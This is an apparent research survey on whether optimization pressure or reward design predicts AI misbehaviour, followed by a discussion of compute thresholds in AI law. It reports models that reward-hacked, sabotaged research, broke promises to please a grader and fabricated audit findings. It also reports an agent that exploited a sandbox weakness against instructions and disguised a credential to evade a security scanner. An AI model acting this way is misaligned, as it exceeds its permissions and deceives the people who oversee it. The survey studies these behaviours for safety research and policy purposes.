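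These results come from simulations, and the models may have recognized that they were simulations. Still, they are strong evidence that a learned trait can make a system much more dangerous without making it much more capable. The trait was a willingness to get a high score in ways the designers didn't intend, so it was itself a tendency to optimize for the score more ruthlessly than other models did.

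## Does misbehaviour grow as optimization pressure grows?

Claude Opus 4.8 carried out Anthropic's simulated version of the Hugging Face attack only after training in environments that encouraged reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. That training may have pushed too hard toward high scores, or it may have rewarded the wrong things. Limiting optimization pressure should make models safer if the amount of pressure is to blame, but if the reward is to blame, regulators couldn't use a measure of pressure to identify which models to worry about.

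Developers apply optimization pressure in training, by rewarding some outputs over others, and at run time, by letting a model think, act and retry for longer.

### When cheating on code spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive and sabotaged research in other settings. They had first trained the model on invented documents about cheating (synthetic document finetuning), then used reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models trained to write insecure code had similarly turned malicious in unrelated conversations.

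Inoculation prompting, a change in wording, reduced the damage. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model can still earn reward by cheating, so the pressure to cheat is no weaker, but cheating no longer defies the developers' instructions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still generalize badly.

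*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, without the invented documents used in Anthropic's experiment. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in environments it hadn't seen, but it mostly took easy opportunities to get reward and did not become more broadly misaligned. The documents, the choice of model or the tasks might explain the difference from Anthropic's result. Whatever the cause, how much a model cheats in training is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

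### Do models learn to follow the grader?

A model can find a hack by trial and error without any concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, studied a more deliberate behaviour, which they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

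Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that wants to help its users act the same whenever the grader rewards what the users want. The researchers therefore created conflicts between the grader's preferences and the users'. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. If each copy then uses the quotation marks its supposed grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users. To check the method, the researchers built three models that each deliberately tried to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time.

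They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

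| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much more willing than the early one to break its promise if it thought this would be rewarded, but less willing if it thought the grader rewarded honesty. More training therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded. Without any of these documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so ordinary training had probably led it to believe that finishing the task would be rewarded.

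Reading the models' reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this test. In evaluations designed to draw out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Models can also reason about a grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning increased over training.

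The o3 result is the best evidence here that optimization pressure itself matters, because the checkpoints come from a single run. But the late checkpoint is presumably also more capable, which would help it work out what graders want, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Højmark and colleagues say that a model could become more reward-seeking because it is more aware of its situation, without any extra reinforcement learning.

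The result also may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it shows that reinforcement learning need not produce a measurable increase.

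One possible reason is that variety matters as well as quantity. A habit that earns reward in one coding environment may be useless in the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which reward-seeking reasoning becomes dominant if training covers enough different environments, even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, and the boundary between runs where it becomes dominant and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This is only a toy model, but it gives a reason to expect a long run on one kind of problem to be less risky in this respect than an equally long run on thousands of kinds.

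### The same pressure can push a trait up or down

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposed a more exact way to study such changes. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks down a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it. A trait can be any tendency that someone can score, such as cheating or flattery. The researchers want to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of treating the symptoms. They tested the framework on several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups.

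The basic arithmetic of selection is easiest to see in a separate paper from the month before. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula that biologists already use to describe natural selection, the Price equation:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, *s*) + average of ω Δ*s*

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The selection term is the covariance Cov(ω, *s*), which is positive if the answers that training makes more likely tend to show more of the trait. The transmission term covers cases where the same answer gets a different trait score after the step, which can happen when researchers measure a trait from a model's internal activity. If they score only the text, Δ*s* is zero and selection explains the whole change.

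Suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint from the user, and half its answers are right. The developer rewards only right answers, and one training step makes every right answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely. If 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones agree with the hint, then half of all answers agree before the step. After it, the share is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56. The model now agrees with users more often, although the developer did not reward agreement.

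| Right answers that agree with the hint | Wrong answers that agree | Change in overall agreement | KL divergence of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +6 points | 0.02 nats |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.02 nats |
| 20% | 80% | −6 points | 0.02 nats |

In all three cases the developer gives the same reward and the step moves the model equally far. Someone who knew only the KL divergence couldn't tell whether the model was becoming more or less likely to flatter.

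The covariance is also the product of three numbers: how unevenly the step changes the probabilities of answers, how much the trait varies between answers, and how closely the changes in probability correlate with the trait. In the first row these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and their product is the 6-point change. Only the first number measures pressure. Doubling it would double the change, but if either of the others is zero, pressure in that step will have no effect through selection, however strong it is.

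Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. They rewarded only correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question. Afterwards they checked whether the model followed wrong suggestions on 512 questions.

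Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing, so following it would often have earned reward. The researchers never rewarded agreement itself. They call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker.

The formula's predictions closely matched the measured changes, but calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. The formula therefore explains a change that has already happened and can't by itself forecast what the next thousand updates will do. Its close fit is mainly evidence that the researchers can estimate the terms from samples, which would still be useful to a developer who wants to catch a trait while it is spreading.

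A model's inclinations before training also matter, because this kind of training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about patterns of thought, predicting them from how likely they were before training and how far they lead to behaviour that training reinforces.

### Giving different rewards

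Developers can change what they reward without training any less. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens early actions that lead to reward later. Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. It may learn to write easy tests, because they make the program more likely to pass.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to prevent this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For each step,

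training reward = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's future prospects. Reward from later steps doesn't flow back to earlier ones. In the example, an overseer who sees the easy tests would give them a low score, and the agent would gain nothing from them when the program later passed. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

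This reduces hacks that take several steps to set up. Single-step hacks remain, which *MONA* describes as easier to deal with. The overseer can also misjudge a step and reward the wrong thing, or withhold approval from a good plan because it is hard to understand.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) shows the effect of a better reward. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation separately, in one version according to how concerning its findings were. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then based the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model, which was harder to exploit.

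Training also included models with nothing to hide, so that the auditor would learn not to raise false alarms. The auditor's audit quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it raised almost no false alarms. With this reward, the auditor improved steadily over three passes through the training data, so more optimization kept helping once the reward was good enough.

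If a developer penalizes the hacks a monitor catches, training can teach the model to cheat undetected, because the hacks the monitor misses still earn full reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from the hacks the monitor caught, but confined that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In their experiments this prevented hacks, including ones the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned its task. They tested only small models and simple monitors, so it is unclear whether the bad behaviour would be as well confined in a large model.

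Reinforcement learning can also encourage good traits directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Training ran for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The model improved on alignment tests, including in subject areas outside its training, and was harder to make misbehave by asking it to play a harmful character. Results were much weaker on two other models. The researchers suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

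### Do longer runs produce more consistent mistakes?

At run time, extra thinking and extra attempts can help a model pursue a wrong goal more effectively. They can also give it more chances to get confused. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure grows. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

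error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. A score of 0 means a model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its failures are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose code has to pass two tests. One model always passes the first and always fails the second. Another passes each test half the time. Both score 50% on average, but the first model's incoherence is 0 because its results never vary. The second model's average result on each test is ½, which is ½ short of success, so its squared bias is ¼. Its variance is also ¼, so its incoherence is ½.

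Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Failures were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Task difficulty could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were less consistent, though about as successful.

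Incoherence went down somewhat when the researchers increased the models' reasoning budgets, so allowing a model more time doesn't seem to make it erratic. An unusually long attempt may be long because the model is confused.

Model size had mixed effects on how consistent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a synthetic task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimization algorithm. As these networks grew, variance came to account for most of their error.

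The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This usefully challenges the assumption that stronger systems must be more coherent. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better. If a model passes a single test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence is *p*. Improving from a 10% to a 90% pass rate raises incoherence from 0.1 to 0.9. The comparison between long and short attempts is stronger evidence than the trends with model size, because long and short attempts succeeded at about the same rate.

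The measure also works only if someone has defined the right result. It records how consistently a model misses that target, so it can't easily detect whether the model is pursuing a different one. Random mistakes are also easier to remove than consistent ones, because averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers reduced incoherence. A developer who uses more computation on each question to combine answers would therefore be left mostly with consistent mistakes, though averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

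### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff's use of a model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. When the model ran into the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it worked, it often looked for a way around them, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

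In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly, and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work. Earlier models had failed to find a weakness and given up on that part.

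On another occasion, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner wouldn't recognize it, and openly explained what it was doing. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result. A safeguard that checks one action at a time could therefore miss the misbehaviour.

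Short tests can miss such behaviour because small chances of success add up over many attempts, even if the agent's skill and aims stay the same. A persistent agent that tries something different after every failure may also look erratic while it keeps working toward the same result, so variety in its actions is less reassuring.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new tests from its failures. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and that training for this skill kept the model aligned for longer. Similarly, Anthropic found that a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within a few turns. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

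When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI gives no rates of misbehaviour before and after the changes, so it is hard to know how much each one helped. But it made them while still allowing long runs, which suggests that run length is only part of the problem.

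### Is the amount or the reward the better predictor?

In these studies, what training rewards predicts whether and how a model will misbehave better than optimization pressure does. Rosu and Wang's auditor fabricated findings under one reward and improved under another. Soubki and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed how often flattery happened to earn it, which was enough to change the model's behaviour.

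Optimization pressure predicts the size of its effect on behaviour better than whether that effect is harmful. The o3 run made the model's behaviour more dependent on the grader, and long runs gave OpenAI's model time to get past barriers that had stopped other models. Extra pressure is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but its effect can also be beneficial, as it was when the late o3 checkpoint predicted that the grader would reward honesty.

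The evidence would be stronger if someone trained copies of one large model for different lengths of time, under several rewards with known flaws, and measured misbehaviour throughout. Soubki and colleagues come closest, but they used a model with half a billion parameters and studied a single harmless trait.

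## How well does training compute stand in for optimization strength?

Governments already track one kind of optimization pressure: training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws in Europe and the United States use it to pick out AI models for extra scrutiny. This works well only if the models trained with the most compute are usually the ones that could do the most damage.

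### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining a language model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and a token is a word or part of a word. When the model reads a token, it multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those the rule counts only the weights in use.

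Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model has to generate its answers before it can learn from them. Generation takes roughly two extra operations per weight for each token, and developers also use compute to generate answers that they then discard.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed but averages 40% of that during a training run. Then 32,000 such chips running for 90 days perform about 10²⁶ operations. This method is useful to outsiders, who may be able to find out how many chips a data centre holds but rarely know how large a model is.

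### How compute became a legal threshold

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, so others can detect them. Governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Compute can also be measured, so a law can set a numerical threshold.

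President Biden set a training compute threshold in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), no model on the market had crossed it at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10²⁶. By then, state law was using the same number independently of the order.

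| Instrument | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted, then amended in March 2026 to match California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Draft in the House of Representatives |

European law presumes that a general-purpose model past the threshold poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, unless the developer can show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

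According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping pretraining early and doing the rest of the work afterwards.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter that triggers notification and closer evaluation. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

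Two advantages claimed for compute also appear in California's law. When the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Compute passes the first test easily. The second is harder, because Europe and the United States have both relied on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that neither has set up an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies keep records of chip use and power consumption for billing. Classifiers using this kind of data have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against someone who disguises a training run. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations,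 but these were designed for finding faults, and people can access them through the chip's firmware. Outside verification therefore works best for now on developers who aren't trying to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), a group of experts advising California, came to a conclusion close to Heim and Koessler's. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise governments to start with a policy's goal and to be ready to replace the metric itself, as well as the number, when technology changes.

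Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, was much more critical in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute can go with less risk. She also objected that compute thresholds ignore what happens to a model after training.

Heim and Koessler could accept much of this. A first filter can flag some harmless models without much harm, since later evaluations will clear them. It fails if it lets dangerous models through, because nobody will evaluate them. So the important question is how capable a model can be while staying under the compute threshold.

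### The same model for a sixth of the compute

The relationship between training compute and optimization strength changes every year because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put AI systems and benchmarks on one scale, so that systems can be compared even if they never took the same tests. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach a given capability level with about a sixth of the compute they needed the year before.

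| Years later | Compute needed to match a 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations in two years, using a 36th of the compute. After about 15 months, the compute needed to match it would fall below the European threshold, which is ten times lower than the American ones.

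The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for some abilities probably falls much more slowly. But other estimates also suggest rapid change. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, projected that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including gains from better hardware. At sixfold a year, better algorithms alone would cut the compute needed by a factor of nearly 7,800 over the same period.

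Developers have mostly used better algorithms to build stronger models, not to save money. Ansari says that the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. If algorithmic efficiency also improves sixfold a year, the combined effect equals a 24-fold annual increase in compute with unchanged methods. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 56% of that growth. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a somewhat higher guess for their share of overall AI progress, perhaps 60% or 80%. On either estimate, a regulator who tracks only compute would miss more than half of the improvement.

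### Should the threshold go up or down?

A regulator who wants a compute threshold to mark a fixed level of capability has to lower it as algorithms improve. At the estimated rate of improvement, that means dividing it by six every year.

Much of the pressure is to raise the thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that rules will cover a large number of models unless governments do so. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The center thinks covering that many models would burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and it wants the category to stay small. Some researchers have also recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act names improvements in algorithms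 and hardware as reasons to do so.

These proposals treat danger as something only the most advanced models have. That makes sense if society adapts, for example because defenders use last year's best model to fix the software flaws it could exploit. It makes less sense for a danger that persists. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026, an equally capable model could presumably still do so in 2030, even if 200 others had used as much compute by then. Regulators have to keep raising a compute threshold if they want it to cover only the most advanced models, and keep lowering it as algorithms improve if they want it to cover every model with a given level of capability, so no single number can do both for long.

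### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Many used "considerably less", and public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low compute use to rapid algorithmic progress.

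California's definition of a frontier model therefore excludes some models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, because the law applies that term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. The European threshold would also cover any Claude model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But a company that used equally efficient methods and never trained a larger model could reach the frontier without meeting the American definitions.

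*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee clarified that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning. The disclosure would matter less if the figure left it out, since reinforcement learning has driven much recent progress.

Anthropic had seemed to expect its later models to pass 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. In March 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below that level and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). They may well have been bigger, but most of those released in 2026 were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

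Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, had guessed that early versions of Claude Opus 4 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. He revised this in a reply to backslashN, suggesting that the training used about half as many chips as he had thought and probably a different number format. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time could perform 4.4 times as many operations. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for their precision.

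His error shows that even a careful outsider working from public information can misjudge whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. It doesn't show that compute is impossible to verify, since an inspector with access to a company's records would have done much better.

California must reconsider its definition, and its Department of Technology has to send the first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out proposals from November for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. As the announcement describes them, neither proposal depends on the size of a single training run.

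### Compute spent after training

Training thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. Ansari's *Beyond Training* found that neither the European and American thresholds nor a British code of practice attaches any duty to run-time compute. He says a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or samples many answers. The reduction must vary a great deal between tasks, because extra attempts help most when a good one can be reliably recognized, as in much programming and hacking.

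Most evaluations limit how much compute an AI agent can use before it has to stop. Raising that limit doesn't change the model's training compute, but *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that it changes how capable agents appear, how difficult the tasks they can solve are, and even how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance. The institute had already found in March 2026 that modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity.

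Adding a second threshold for run-time compute would be difficult. The earlier model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write each token, so an agent that writes 10 million tokens on one long task uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one six-millionth of the compute used to train the model. A threshold low enough to catch one dangerous run would also catch an enormous number of harmless ones, and monitoring individual queries would intrude on users' privacy far more than counting operations in a training run does.

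### Copying a larger model

A developer can also get a capable model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a stronger one. The student needs much less compute than its teacher did because the teacher's answers are good training data. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision. California's wording, which New York adopted, counts the operations used to train and modify a model and does not mention those used to train its teacher.

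Distillation is already common. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies covertly using networks of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on an industrial scale. It says that the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, and that distilled models have been released without safeguards to match their abilities. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious. It also reports early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%, which suggests that developers can make their models harder to copy.

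In *Beyond Training*, Ansari cites a study by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos that identifies other ways to stay under a threshold. A developer could fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or expand a model that someone else has trained. A law can cover some of these by counting all the compute in a model's history, provided the developer knows that history.

After training, developers can compress a model by storing its weights less precisely or removing the least useful ones. Ansari points out that people can then run models on consumer hardware with abilities that once required a data centre. This weakens the case for using compute as a first filter, because some kinds of harm have never required the best model available. A criminal sending thousands of people personalized scam messages needs a model that writes convincingly and costs little per message.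 A small model on a home computer may suit this better than a frontier model, since no company can see the messages or close the account.

Harms such as scams are serious, but they are not the ones Yudkowsky and others had in mind when they linked danger to optimization power. A threshold meant to guard against global catastrophe could reasonably leave out a model that is only useful for scams, but it would have to cover a small model that had learned from a large one how to break into computer networks.

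### What does a FLOP measure?

Training compute is a count of operations, so it measures the effort that went into training. If a software fault ruins a training run, the count is the same as if the run had succeeded. Effort is a good guide to optimization power only while the training method stays the same, and every improvement in algorithms changes the method.

Training compute is therefore much better for comparing models made at about the same time with similar methods. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability, and it probably is for models released by one developer in the same year. Using it to compare a 2026 model with one from 2023 would be badly misleading.

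Training compute is a crude measure even of optimization pressure, because you can't tell from the total what the training selected for. Suppose two models each take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Almost all of the first model's operations go to predicting text, while half of the second's go to reinforcement learning. SB 53 would treat the two alike, but there is reason to examine the second more closely, because in the o3 experiment, more reinforcement learning made a model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's capabilities a good deal while its pretraining loss stays nearly the same, as several Claude models illustrate.

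The power a system exerts also depends on how many copies people run and what they connect those copies to. The attack on Hugging Face involved 700 agents. A single copy of the model behind it would have had the same training compute but almost certainly much less effect.

### Can anyone reach the frontier without a lot of compute?

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his disclosure, because finding a more efficient method takes many experiments, most of which are not counted in the compute total for a released model. A company might use far more compute in a year on experiments than on the final training run that benefits from them. Distillation also depends on someone else having built a strong model first. CNAS expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, and the previous year's abilities to spread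 quickly to everyone else.

The largest models may also still be above the line. Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 releases, so the strongest of them, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would need 10²⁶ to match it now and more to match its successors. The 3 × 10²⁶ figure and the threefold gain are both guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Companies with many chips can also use the better methods, so they should usually stay ahead.

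Some proposed international agreements would slow AI development by monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching all the hardware capable of using them. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a dangerous model could be trained on a smaller cluster than the plan's supporters thought. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier to run and that a pause could not last as long.

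In the hardware example, training a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 90 days took 32,000 chips. After two years of sixfold annual improvements in algorithms, about 900 chips would be enough to match it, and an inspector would have a much harder time finding them. Publishing the algorithms would make the problem worse, because a secret project could then use the best methods without running its own experiments.

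For these reasons, compute is more useful for judging companies than for judging models. The number of chips a company has is good evidence of whether it could train the next record-setting model. The size of a training run is much weaker evidence that the resulting model is safe, now that some runs below 10²⁶ have advanced the frontier.

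## Do pretraining loss or capability scores track it better?

Training compute measures what a developer puts into a model, while pretraining loss and capability scores measure how well the resulting model performs. If a better algorithm produces an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the compute figure falls, but the loss and the scores stay about the same.

### What a language model's loss measures

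During pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is an average penalty for how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 10%. The penalties are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 0.83. Researchers calculate the loss on held-out text, which the model hasn't trained on, so that memorizing doesn't help. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, which is why people also call the loss log-perplexity.

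Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token with probability *p*, so the four tokens above would take 4.8 bits in total. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Training a model to predict text should produce general ability, because almost any knowledge or skill helps to predict some text. For example, working out what a program is for helps to predict its next line, and following the argument of a proof helps to predict its end. Loss is also a better predictor of how models of different sizes behave than their size or training compute.

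But because the loss is an average over all tokens, it can hide large improvements in reasoning. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an expression. Suppose only 1% of tokens require real reasoning, and on those a new model gives the right answer a probability of 50%, where the old one gave it 10%. The loss would fall by only 0.016 nats.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

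On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The last column below converts each loss, assuming natural logarithms, into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

| Point on the curve | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
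| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

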